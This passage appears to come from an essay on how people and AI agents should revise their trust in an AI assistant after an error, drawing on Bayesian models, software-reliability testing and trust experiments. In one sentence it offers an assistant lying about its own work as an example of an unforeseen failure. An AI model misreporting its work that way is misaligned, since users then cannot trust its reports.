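Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*. People repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, so they keep testing the options they overrate but stop testing the ones they underrate. This biases them against new and risky alternatives, even if they have no particular dislike of risk.

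To see the effect, suppose each of the 1,000 firms switches permanently to the clerk if an error raises its expected error rate above 15 per cent, which happens if the error comes in the first six answers. About 37 of the 50 firms with faulty copies will switch, and so will about 6 of the 950 firms with sound ones. The other 13 firms with faulty copies happen to get six good answers, but they will soon discover the fault because they are still using the copies. The 6 firms that gave up sound copies will go on paying $6 an answer instead of 20 cents and never learn of their mistake.

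The effect can occur even when the user cuts back without quitting. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, imagines a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. If the two average above zero, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The average of all the draws is then −0.14 in expectation, and it is negative 59 per cent of the time. If the first two draws average −1, the expected final average is still −0.67, because one more draw does little to dilute them, whereas ten more draws bring a starting average of +1 down to an expected 0.17.

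A Bayesian allows for the size of the sample, so Bayesian beliefs are correct on average. But Denrell proves that, in this kind of setting, most Bayesians still end up underestimating the option, while a minority overestimate it by enough to keep the average correct.

Denrell and March point out that people can protect themselves by adapting more slowly or less precisely, but they will also stay longer with options that really are poor. A firm that ignored its first error would keep using the 6 sound copies, but also the 37 faulty ones.

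Even a user who keeps using a machine may learn little about whether it is right. A doctor who overrules its recommendation to perform a biopsy, for example, gets no biopsy result. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan study a person who supervises a machine in high-stakes decisions like this one. According to Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, such a person doesn't always find out whether the machine was right, especially after deciding against the follow-up it recommended.

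The firm's customers complain about every error, but most users of AI get no such feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few interactions when the experimenters gave them the correct answers. It also notes that people mostly ask such models about things they don't know, so errors are hard for them to notice. Using a model without checking its answers can therefore give them almost as little evidence about its accuracy as not using it.

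### Checking, limiting and diagnosing

One option between full reliance and none is to keep the assistant for work where mistakes are cheap. If an error in an internal note costs $10 and the assistant's expected error rate is 18.3 per cent, a note costs $1.83 from the assistant unchecked, $3.18 from the assistant with a check and $5.05 from the clerk. The firm should therefore stop using the assistant for customers but keep using it for notes. However, the firm will learn from the notes only if someone notices the errors in them.

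The firm could also pay for a diagnosis. Suppose the supplier can inspect the copy and tell for certain whether it is faulty, and the firm needs 1,000 more answers. The firm would use the clerk, for $6,000, if the copy is faulty, and otherwise send the assistant's answers unchecked, for $200. The diagnosis is worth the amount by which it lowers the firm's expected cost, compared with the best choice without it.

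| Clean trials before the error | Probability of "faulty" after | Best choice without a diagnosis | Cost of that choice | Value of a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | Clerk | $6,000 | $503 |
| 5 | 78% | Clerk | $6,000 | $1,299 |
| 10 | 53% | Check | $5,142 | $1,850 |
| 20 | 11% | Check | $3,458 | $2,619 |
| 50 | 0.02% | Send unchecked | $206 | $5 |

For the first row, the calculation is an 8.7 per cent chance that the copy is sound, times a saving of $5.80 an answer, times 1,000 answers. Diagnosis is worth most in the fourth row, where the firm thinks its copy is probably sound but the risk of acting on that belief is too high. It is worth less when distrust is greatest, because it will probably only confirm that the copy is faulty.

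But if the supplier will replace a file found to be corrupt, inspection and replacement together are worth up to $5,800 in the first row, because the firm ends up with a sound copy either way.

An unreliable inspection is worth much less. In the third row, an inspection that is right nine times in ten, for both sound and faulty copies, is worth $341 instead of $1,850. After a good result, the chance of a fault would still be 11 per cent, so the firm would have to keep checking.

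The table also assumes that the firm would otherwise stick to one choice for all 1,000 answers. It could instead run its own diagnosis by checking some of them. After an error on the first answer, it could check the next 30, then send the rest unchecked if all 30 were right and use the clerk if any was wrong. Checking the 30 would cost about $200, only $20 more than the clerk would charge for them. A sound copy would pass 97 per cent of the time and a faulty one about once in 800 times. The trial would cut the expected total cost from $6,000 to $5,583, saving $417 of the $503 that a perfect diagnosis would save.

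A cutoff of 15 per cent is therefore too low for a firm with a lot of work left, for the reason Keller and Rady give. The trial would save about $12 with 100 answers left but lose $11 with 50. Users who need an assistant only occasionally have less reason to try it again.

### Testing after a failure and a repair

Time alone should restore some trust if faults get repaired. Suppose the supplier has a 10 per cent chance each month of finding and fixing a fault, and new faults are too rare to matter. A firm that quit when it thought the assistant was 91 per cent likely to be faulty should lower that probability to 74 per cent after two months, even without seeing any new answers. The assistant's expected error rate is then 14.8 per cent, and checking its answers costs slightly less than using the clerk. After a year the probability is 26 per cent, and a firm that quit for good misses the savings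 from using the assistant again.

If the supplier announces a repair, the user needs to know how much good performance to ask for. Safety engineers faced this question with software for shutting down a nuclear reactor. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a requirement that the software fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, or situations that call for a shutdown. An assessor who starts from a uniform prior needs 4,602 simulated demands without a failure to be 99 per cent sure that the software meets this requirement.

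If the software fails on a demand, the developers must find and remove the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. Its supporters thought this cautious because it gives no credit for earlier success, but Littlewood and Wright object that it also ignores the failure. Software that fails once in 1,000 demands passes such a test about once in 100 attempts, so a developer who could keep trying would eventually pass.

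Both rules instead take the whole record into account. Under the first, the assessor must again become 99 per cent sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Under the second, the assessor must be about 99 per cent sure that the software will get through its next 46 demands without a failure.

| Demand on which the first failure came | Further failure-free demands, first rule | Further failure-free demands, second rule |
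|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the first rule, the long clean record still counts, so a late failure makes the next test shorter than the original one, whereas under the second rule a failure always makes the next test longer. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second rule for safety-critical systems. Being 99 per cent sure that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 leaves a 1 per cent chance that it is higher, with no limit on how much higher, and the first rule does not account for how bad that could be.

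The second rule is stricter because each failure counts again in the prediction. For a system that runs continuously, the chance of getting through a further time t₀ without a failure, after j failures in a total time t, is

(t / (t + t₀))^(j + 1)

One failure squares the fraction, so the total test time has to roughly double to restore the same chance. After two failures, it has to roughly triple.

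These figures are far higher than the firm's 30 checked answers because the firm only has to distinguish a copy that fails on one answer in five from one that fails on one in 1,000.

Littlewood and Wright assume that a repair neither improves the software nor damages it. They defend giving no credit for the repair, since the fault might have caused only a tiny share of the failures. They concede that assuming no damage is not cautious enough, because a bad repair could introduce a worse fault, and leave that problem open. The problem is serious for AI assistants because a repair may change the model or its instructions for every task at once. Replaying the original mistake, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5, can show whether that failure has gone, but not whether the repair broke something else.

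### When test results may be correlated

All of these calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if an assessor isn't sure the trials are independent. They add one number to the model, the probability that a trial fails if the previous one failed. If it equals the overall failure rate, the trials are independent. If it is higher, failures come in runs, and so do successes.

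They also don't require a complete prior. The assessor states a few beliefs, such as 5 per cent confidence that results come in runs, and the method finds the lowest confidence in the software consistent with those beliefs. As successful tests accumulate, this confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose an assessor wants software that fails less than once in 10,000 demands. They give a 75 per cent chance that it fails once in 100,000 demands and a 20 per cent chance that it fails just over once in 10,000, with failures independent from one demand to the next in both cases. They give the remaining 5 per cent chance to software that has the second failure rate overall but, in any one test, either passes every demand or fails every one.

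| Tests, all successful | Confidence that the rate is low enough | Same, if the assessor is sure that tests are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 40,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 85% | practically 100% |
| 300,000 | 43% | practically 100% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | practically 100% |

At first the successes rule out the software that fails independently at the higher rate. But even good software should fail about ten times in a million demands, so a million straight successes are evidence against it too. The "all or nothing" software has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing a test of any length, so it is soon the only explanation left. In practice, such a long run of successes could mean that the test cases were too easy or that the people marking them missed the failures.

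Salako and Zhao extend the method to tests with failures in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), and find that a failure can increase confidence in the software. In the simplified version, one failure after 300,000 successes, followed by another success, rules out the all-or-nothing explanation and raises confidence from 43 per cent to practically 100. Their worst-case analysis gives much less confidence, because the assessor must then consider software whose failures come in shorter runs. Confidence can still approach certainty, but each additional failure requires a great deal more testing, and consecutive failures require more than isolated ones. If the assessor's initial confidence in the software is too weak compared with their suspicion of correlation, no amount of testing will help.

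A user whose assistant has a perfect record on routine questions is in a similar position. The record may be perfect because the questions were easy or because nobody noticed the errors. An occasional visible mistake is at least evidence that someone would notice one.

Confidence doesn't collapse this way if the software might have no faults, which is plausible for a simple shutdown system. With a 70 per cent prior chance of no faults and a 5 per cent chance of correlated results, the assessor's confidence would level off near 93 per cent.

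### One failure in a self-driving car

The software in a self-driving car can't realistically be expected to be perfect, because it has to interpret an endless variety of scenes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre.

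They ask how much failure-free operation would restore an assessor's 95 per cent confidence after a single failure. The assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that the monitor errs at most about once in ten billion decisions. If the first failure comes after roughly 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor would need, in the worst case, about ten trillion more without a failure. At ten decisions a second per car, 100,000 cars would have to drive day and night for almost four months to make that many.

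That figure depends on knowing which kind of failure occurred, and on evidence that neither kind can be rarer than one in 10^15. If the log records only that the monitor failed, the requirement is about a thousand times smaller, so a vaguer log makes recovery look easier even though the monitor is the same. If the assessor knows the kind of failure but has evidence only of a minimum rate for the two kinds combined, no finite amount of driving is enough. The assessor might have trusted the monitor because they believed it almost never made that kind of error, and one such error refutes the belief, as in Keller and Rady's conclusive breakdown.

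These are worst cases over every prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, so an assessor who could justify a more specific prior might recover confidence much sooner. But the calculation assumes that decisions are independent, which is unlikely when a car drives through the same bad weather for an hour. Salako and Muhammad tested that assumption separately for records without failures and found that, with any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence again rose at first and then fell towards zero.

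## Whether people's sharp distrust follows the models or neglects the record

The calculations so far began with a stated prior, but real users seldom state their beliefs before an error. A researcher who sees only the fall in trust has to guess those beliefs, and can defend almost any reaction by choosing a suitable guess. If a user's trust collapses after 99 correct answers and one error, the researcher can say that the user must already have suspected something that would justify the collapse.

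### Almost any reaction fits some prior

This defence nearly always works. In *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, Shmaya and Yariv (2016) prove that if laboratory subjects may hold any view about how the experiment works, any behaviour is consistent with Bayesian updating, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness.

*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) reaches a similar result in a setting where irrational updating is easier to detect. A researcher sees the exact beliefs of a very large group of people who start with the same prior, receive independent evidence and update in the same way. If there are finitely many possibilities and nobody has ruled any of them out, every pattern of later beliefs is still consistent with Bayes' rule.

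Suppose that all 1,000 firms in the running example start by thinking that their copy has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, and that after one answer they all put the chance at 90 per cent. Each firm may have updated correctly, even though the result looks absurd. If it believed that one answer in 20 is alarming and that nine in ten alarming answers come from faulty copies, then 90 per cent is the correct estimate after an alarming answer. In that case, the firms were wrong only about how often alarming answers occur.

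Older results are stricter because they limit what people may believe about the evidence. Molavi shows that Shmaya and Yariv's condition assumes that people consider possible exactly the kinds of evidence that occur. A more familiar condition, that the average belief must not change, assumes that people also know how often each kind occurs. The table shows which patterns across the 1,000 firms count as Bayesian under each assumption.

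| Probability of "faulty" after one answer | Firms may believe anything about the evidence | Firms know which kinds of evidence occur | Firms also know how often each kind occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at all 1,000 firms | Yes | No | No |
| 90% at 999 firms, 4% at one | Yes | Yes | No |
| 91.3% at 11 firms, 4.04% at 989 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two-type mixture predicts the pattern in the last row. A researcher can call the other patterns unreasonable only by knowing what the firms could have known about the evidence. Shmaya and Yariv suggest that an experimenter can often ensure this by generating the evidence during the experiment, but nobody does that for the customers of a commercial assistant.

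Consistency with Bayes' rule is also a weak defence, because the prior can be wrong. The 1,000 firms in the first row can be cleared of neglecting their prior only because they gave a 1-in-20 chance to something that happened every time.

### Why asking afterwards does not help

If researchers ask users what they believed before an error, the answers may be unreliable, for reasons given in *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks* (Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 2010). In one survey after the 11 September 2001 attacks, about 40 per cent of law students said they had thought the risk of terrorism was higher before the attacks than they did when surveyed. In a later survey of professional-school and business students, more than two thirds said so. Yet most Americans had never imagined an attack on that scale. Kousky and colleagues suspect misremembering, self-justification or *hindsight bias*, the tendency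 to think, after learning an outcome, that it had been likely all along.

Such a memory can distort a user's account of their trust in an assistant. Someone who now says "I never really trusted it" makes the fall in trust look smaller than it was, and someone who now remembers having suspected a hidden fault supplies the prior that would justify a large fall. For the firm whose first answer was wrong, remembering a suspicion of one in 20 instead of one in 1,000 raised the chance of a fault from 17 to 91 per cent. A user who had never thought of the fault had no earlier estimate to remember.

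Kousky and colleagues distinguish *virgin risks*, which people have neither experienced nor considered, from *experienced risks*. They conjecture that people revise their probability estimates too much after a virgin risk occurs and too little after an experienced one does. For example, if an unimagined event should raise people's estimate of its probability from 0.01 to 1 per cent, they might raise it to 5 per cent. One reason is that an increase from zero feels larger than an equal increase from a higher starting point. Another is that an event becomes much easier to recall after its first occurrence, but only slightly easier after its third.

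Their evidence comes from house prices around St. Louis, Missouri, after the 1993 flood. The 100-year zones, where the yearly flood risk is about 1 in 100, stand for experienced risk, since sellers there had to disclose the danger and owners with a mortgage had to buy flood insurance. The 500-year zones, where the yearly risk is about 1 in 500, had no such rules and had not flooded in the years before 1993. After the flood, prices in the 500-year zones fell by 2 to 5 per cent on average, whether or not the house had flooded. Prices in the 100-year zones hardly moved, although many of those zones had flooded.

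The 2 to 5 per cent fall does not seem excessive. If a flood destroys half the value of a house and buyers discount future losses at 5 per cent a year, a 2 per cent fall in price means that buyers raised their estimate of the yearly risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250, and a 5 per cent fall means about 1 in 140. If the old estimate rested on the equivalent of one flood in 500 years, one more flood should double it, which matches the smaller fall. Some of this land flooded because levees failed, which is a reason to doubt the levees as well as the estimates of extreme weather. Prices also fell by 6 to 10 per cent throughout the towns on the flooded rivers, compared with the interior of the county, so something other than flood risk, such as damage to local business, may have contributed.

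The unchanged prices in the 100-year zones look more like a mistake. Two centuries of records are too few to measure a 1-in-100 risk precisely, building along the rivers had been raising that risk, and the 1993 flood was more severe than any before. But buyers who had read the disclosure and paid for the insurance may already have allowed for most of this. Kousky and colleagues conjecture that people overreact to unimagined risks and leave others to test it, and these prices are better evidence that people underreact to familiar ones.

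If the conjecture holds for AI, people will tend to overreact when an assistant first fails in a way they hadn't considered, such as lying about its own work, and underreact to the tenth invented citation. A large loss of trust after a new kind of failure can still be correct, because the user has to account for a possibility that the old estimate left out.

### Predictions that a user's reaction can contradict

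Researchers can do better by recording beliefs before the error and observing how the reaction varies with circumstances. The table gives the fall in estimated reliability, in percentage points, for four users of the firm's assistant. One starts with a uniform prior and assumes independent trials. Another thinks 5 per cent of copies are faulty from the start. A third expects shifts and thinks a sound copy has a 1 per cent chance of breaking before each answer. The last ignores the record and judges the error only by its likelihood ratio of 200.

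| User | Error after 5 correct answers | After 20 | After 100 | After 100, if the user knows that nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | 10.7 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fault from the start | 15.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shifts | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| Ignores the record | 19.5 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

Varying the length of the record cannot separate a user who reasonably expects shifts from one who ignores the record, because both lose about the same trust whenever the error comes. An experimenter can separate them by telling some participants, before the error, that the supplier has changed nothing since the first day. The user who expects shifts should then lose little trust over an error after 100 correct answers, while the one who ignores the record still loses 20 points.

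Neglect also affects beliefs before and after the error. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, study people who underweight their previous belief each time they update. They end up following the most recent evidence, and may even lose confidence in a hypothesis after evidence that supports it. Suppose a firm gives its previous odds a weight of 0.5 (Grether's d) after every answer. It starts at a 5 per cent chance of a faulty copy, and a correct first answer raises that to 16 per cent. After many correct answers it settles at 39 per cent. An error then raises it to 99 per cent, but four correct answers bring it back below 50 per cent, compared with twelve for the firm that expected shifts.

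A user who trusted an assistant almost completely before an error, and still distrusts it weeks later, therefore isn't neglecting the past in this way. The user must have given the good answers some weight to become so confident, and must still be giving the error some weight to stay distrustful. The user may have read too much into the error, or may have stopped using the assistant and so seen no evidence that could correct the distrust.

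People may also jump between explanations instead of weighing them. In the experiments in *Weighting Models*, the most common rule was to give full weight to whichever model fitted the data best. Suppose a user of the firm's assistant follows this rule and sees the first error after 23 correct answers. The faulty type fits the whole record slightly better than the sound one, so the user becomes certain of a fault and expects 20 per cent errors. Under Bayes' rule, the chance of a fault is 6 per cent and the expected error rate is 1.3 per cent. If the error follows 24 correct answers, the sound type fits better and the user loses no trust. The same person would seem to overreact or to be complacent depending on a single correct answer.

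### How much a belief may move

Augenblick and Rabin's test compares the movement of a belief with the fall in uncertainty, so a researcher can use it without knowing how strong each piece of evidence was. It can work on a single person who changes their mind often enough. Suppose a user starts at even odds that a copy is faulty, moves to 80 per cent, then swings repeatedly between 80 and 20. Each swing from one to the other adds 0.36 to the total movement. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at even odds has less than a 5 per cent chance of moving more than 2.07 in total, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. The user passes 1.31 after four swings and 2.07 after six.

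A single sharp fall in trust can't fail the test so clearly. When the firm's probability of "faulty" jumps from 5 to 91 per cent, its belief movement is 0.74 (0.86 squared). A Bayesian's total movement can average no more than the initial uncertainty, here 0.0475, so a Bayesian could move by 0.74 up to 6 per cent of the time. That is just too often to reject Bayesian updating under the usual 5 per cent standard. Researchers therefore need data on many users, or on one user who has faced many questions. In the forecasting data, people who changed their minds too much about one event tended to do so about others, so the excess seems to be a stable habit.

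As the first section noted, a single reaction isn't enough to tell whether a user underweighted the record or over-read the error. The measure can help with this too. Augenblick and Rabin show that in simple cases both mistakes produce too much movement in beliefs, but neglecting the prior leaves someone less certain than a Bayesian with the same evidence, while over-reading the evidence leaves them more certain. Telling the two mistakes apart this way requires knowing what a Bayesian would have believed.

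A rational user can fail the test in two situations. The first is when the thing the belief is about can change. The firm that expects shifts moves between 4 and 5 per cent after every correct answer, so its belief about whether the copy is faulty now never settles. A researcher should ask the firm about something fixed, such as whether the copy was already faulty on 1 March. The second situation is when the user's starting belief was wrong. Dietvorst's participants expected far more of the statistical model than it delivered, so many of them would have lost trust even if they had reasoned well.

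### Detecting a change

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, gave people a problem with a known Bayesian answer. In their first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw coloured balls. The draws began from a bin with more red balls than blue, but before each draw the computer might switch permanently to a bin with more blue than red. The participants knew the mixture in each bin and the chance of a switch, and judged how likely the switch was to have happened.

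Massey and Wu propose that people react mainly to the signal, here the colours they see, and too little to the system that produces it. They call this *system neglect*. Two properties of the system matter, the chance of a switch and the diagnosticity of a single ball.

Suppose the first ball is blue. If one bin is 60 per cent red, the other is 60 per cent blue and the chance of a switch is 2 per cent, the probability that the computer has switched is only 3 per cent. If the bins are 90 per cent red and 90 per cent blue and the chance of a switch is 10 per cent, it is 50 per cent. Someone who says 25 per cent in both cases has overreacted in the stable, noisy system and underreacted in the unstable, precise one. Massey and Wu found this pattern in all three of their experiments, two on judging probabilities and one on predicting the next ball.

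They trace the idea to work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on a coin that lands on one side 70 per cent of the time. The evidence for a bias towards heads depends only on the difference between the number of heads and tails, so 32 heads in 60 tosses, with a likelihood ratio of 30, is stronger evidence than four heads in five, with a ratio of 13. But the short run looks more convincing because its proportion of heads is more striking.

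When 30 people later did the ball task in a brain scanner, they behaved on average as if a 1 per cent chance of a switch were 3.7 per cent and a 10 per cent chance were 6.5 per cent. They also treated a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if it were about 2, and a ratio of 9 as if it were about 3.5.

Users with the same habits would overreact to an ordinary mistake by an assistant that seldom changes and always makes some mistakes. Anthropic's instruction to be brief made errors only about 1.3 times as likely, so users who treated each one as a sign of decline would have been reading too much into it. But if a supplier changes the system often and a faulty version makes errors that a sound one almost never makes, users should lose a great deal of trust after one such error, but system neglect predicts that they will lose too little.

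The firm's case is harder to predict, because its shifts may be rare while its errors are highly diagnostic. Suppose the true chance of a shift is 1 in 1,000 and an error has a likelihood ratio of 200. A user who overestimates the chance as 1 in 100 and underestimates the ratio as 20 will still put the probability of a shift at 17 per cent after an error, as a Bayesian would, because the two mistakes cancel. Massey and Wu also stress that system neglect is a relative prediction. People could overreact everywhere or underreact everywhere, as long as they react more strongly, relative to a Bayesian, in stable, noisy systems.

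The laboratory participants had all the numbers needed for a Bayesian calculation. People who use an AI system rarely know how often it changes or how a faulty version would behave, so they may react inaccurately because they lack this information rather than because they neglect it, as the laboratory participants did.

### Telling a change from a fluke

In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) tested whether people learn more from a surprise that marks a lasting change than from a one-off accident. The 39 participants placed a shield on a circle to block balls fired from a cannon at its centre. They first practised with the cannon visible, then had to infer its aim from where earlier balls had landed.

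In one condition, the cannon kept the same aim for a while and then turned to a new random direction. In the other, its aim drifted slowly, and occasionally a ball landed at a random place regardless of the aim. So when a ball lands far from the shield, people should move the shield a lot in the first condition and hardly at all in the second.

Participants did roughly this, though some did it much better than others. After more surprising balls, they moved the shield by a larger share of the miss when the cannon could change direction, and by a smaller share when balls could be flukes. Averaged over the two conditions, surprise had no consistent effect on learning. Brain responses were larger after surprising balls in both conditions, but a larger response on a given trial went with more learning when the cannon could change direction and less when balls could be flukes. By analogy, a user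 startled by an absurd answer need not lose trust in the assistant if they have reason to think it was a fluke.

Li, Marble and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, later ran a similar experiment with colours. On each trial participants saw two coloured patches, reproduced them from memory and predicted the next two. Surprises had a 15 per cent probability. They were lasting changes in the typical colour in one block and flukes in the other, and the instructions explained which. Predictions missed by an average of 37 degrees on the colour wheel in the block with changes and 42 degrees in the block with flukes. A Bayesian model described participants' behaviour better than simpler rules did. Their pupils widened after both likely changes and likely flukes, but wider pupils went with more learning after changes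 and less after flukes.

Both experiments support the models of regime shifts and heavy-tailed noise, since people can apply either when they know which one fits. The participants had learned beforehand what a surprise would mean, and surprises were frequent enough to give them plenty of practice. Someone who sees an assistant's first absurd answer in months has had neither the explanation nor the practice. A fluke and the first error after a bad update look identical, so even a person who handles both perfectly in the laboratory could mistake one for the other.

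### Errors on tasks that look easy

If people judge an AI system as they would judge a person, an error on an easy task should reduce their trust more than an error on a hard one. Suppose a capable tool fails 1 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, while a poor tool fails 20 per cent and 60 per cent. The likelihood ratio in favour of the tool being poor is then 20 after an error on an easy task and 3 after an error on a hard one. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Raux and Dreyfuss, who found that people do estimate accuracy to be lower after an error on an easy task.

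This reasoning assumes that what is easy for people is easy for the machine. The assumption is often false, since AI systems can fail at counting letters and succeed at summarising vast amounts of text. People seem to make it anyway in other settings. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that when people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on someone's behalf, their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's.

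Anthis and colleagues tested how errors on easy tasks affect reliance. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams, some with as few as three boxes and some with seven. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

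Participants may have understood that the tool's abilities don't match what people find easy or hard. If so, errors on easy and hard diagrams should count about equally. But the researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could easily have missed a 2-cent difference. On a separate questionnaire, people's expectations of AI did fall slightly more after errors on easy diagrams. The bids also reflect two effects that could offset each other. An error on an easy diagram may lower a person's opinion of the whole tool, while an error on a hard one is a warning about the hard diagrams still to come.

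The number of errors changed participants' bids less than it would change a Bayesian learner's. After one error in ten tasks, a learner with the uniform prior expects the tool to succeed 83 per cent of the time, so the chance to use it is worth 42 cents. After five errors it is worth 25 cents. The learner's bid falls by 17 cents, but the participants' bids fell by 6 cents, from 27 to 21. Part of the gap may come from dislike of risk, or from participants' doubt that they could write a good prompt, since they had to write their own.

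The experiment can't show how much trust people lost after a first error, because every participant saw at least one. People who had seen only one error bid as though the tool would succeed 54 per cent of the time, but they may have lost a great deal of trust after that error or never had much to begin with.

### Confident mistakes

If an AI assistant says it is 95 per cent sure and turns out to be wrong, either it was unlucky or its stated confidence means little. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied how 200 people learn from such cases. On each of 50 trials, participants saw a cloud of moving dots, and an AI told them which colour was the most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and then learned the answer. The cloud contained equal numbers of each colour, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related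 to its accuracy.

Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which each participant's baseline trust moves after every trial by a fraction of the gap between what happened and what the participant expected. With an overconfident AI, the fraction was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones. With an underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones. When the AI's confidence was about right, the two fractions were closer to equal.

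The reversal rules out the simple explanation that people always punish a machine's errors more than they reward its successes. Participants learned most from whichever outcome showed that the AI's stated confidence was misleading. This supports the view that a diagnostic error deserves a larger reaction than an ordinary one, and that people can tell the two apart at least roughly.

Participants did less well when the AI was right more often at low confidence than at high confidence. In that group 44 per cent failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the others. Those who failed had started with much the same belief that high confidence signals accuracy as those who succeeded, but they revised it far more slowly. After 50 trials they treated the AI's confidence as almost uninformative, when they should have taken high confidence as a warning.

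The AI was right only half the time in every condition, so participants never had a clean record to neglect. The experiment can show that people weigh errors by what they reveal, but not how they would weigh a first confident error against 99 good answers.

### One assistant, several tasks

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues is closer to how people use a general assistant. Each participant worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in random order, with what appeared to be one AI. It was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial.

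Within each task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the Bayesian benchmark. This appears to contradict the claim that users overreact to errors, but the benchmark assumes independent trials and depends on the weight of each person's prior, which the researchers inferred from a few hypothetical questions. Suppose they put a participant's prior at 10 trials when it was really worth 21. After the first trial, the benchmark belief would move one eleventh of the way toward the outcome. The participant would correctly move one twenty-second of the way, but would appear to be updating at half the proper rate.

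The estimate of one half also pools right and wrong answers, so a person who overreacted to errors and hardly noticed successes could have the same average. With ten trials per task, people saw at most nine correct answers before an error, even on the picture questions, so the study doesn't show how they would react to an error after a hundred.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. If a participant's belief in the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard. That would be right if the AI's reliability on one task were unrelated to its reliability on another, but some faults affect everything a system does.

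The example of the firm that used its assistant for contracts and emails helps us judge the size of this effect. When one fault in five was system-wide, a contract error raised the expected error rate for emails by about a fifth as much as it raised the rate for contracts, and when half were system-wide, by about half as much. A Bayesian who thought that three or four faults in ten affect the whole system would therefore show a carry-over of 3 to 4 points in 10. That belief was wrong about this simulated AI, whose accuracy the experimenters had set separately for each task, but participants had no way of knowing it. The carry-over could reflect either a sensible belief in shared faults or a careless failure to separate tasks. An experimenter could distinguish the two by telling participants that different systems handle the different tasks and seeing whether the carry-over disappears.

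### When the user is a language model

AI agents increasingly check each other's work, and their reactions to a failure are easier to study than people's because an experimenter can erase their memory. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had teams of four agents play a series of games in which they needed the answers to four puzzles to escape a room. An agent could spend a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. An agent that used a wrong answer could be eliminated, and the game eliminated one agent at random in any round when nobody tried to escape. Three agents ran on the same language model. The fourth was a script, so Chen could decide when it failed.

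Chen treats less checking as more trust, and compares each model with a version that has no memory of earlier games. When the partner was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3. When the partner failed twice after three good games, the same model's checking rose to 2.5.

A single failure in the first game had a lasting effect. Over the ten good games that followed, Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.1 checks a game, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 2.8, slightly more than its memoryless version. A Bayesian who expected some partners to be faulty from the start would also react strongly to an error on the first trial. But ten good games should have restored much of the lost trust, unless the fault was one that rarely shows.

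The timing of the failures also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its later checks at a partner that had failed in games 1 and 2, but 24 per cent at one that had failed in games 1 and 5. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. Under the independent-trial model the two schedules should have the same effect by the end, and a learner who thinks partners can change should worry more about the more recent failure. Chen suggests that the agents, which carried a written summary from game to game, turned two failures in a row into the simple story that the partner was unreliable.

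Part of the difference comes from how Chen calculated the averages, which cover the games in which the partner was right. When the partner failed in games 1 and 5, three of those games came before the second failure. If the agents behaved in those three games as they did after a single failure, including them would account for more than a third of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 and almost none of it for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

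The models also differed in which partners they checked. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48 per cent of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 7 per cent when it had no memory. The two Claude models spread their checks across the whole team. Some uncertainty about which partner had failed was reasonable, because an agent never saw a wrong answer directly and had to infer it from a conflict or a failed escape.

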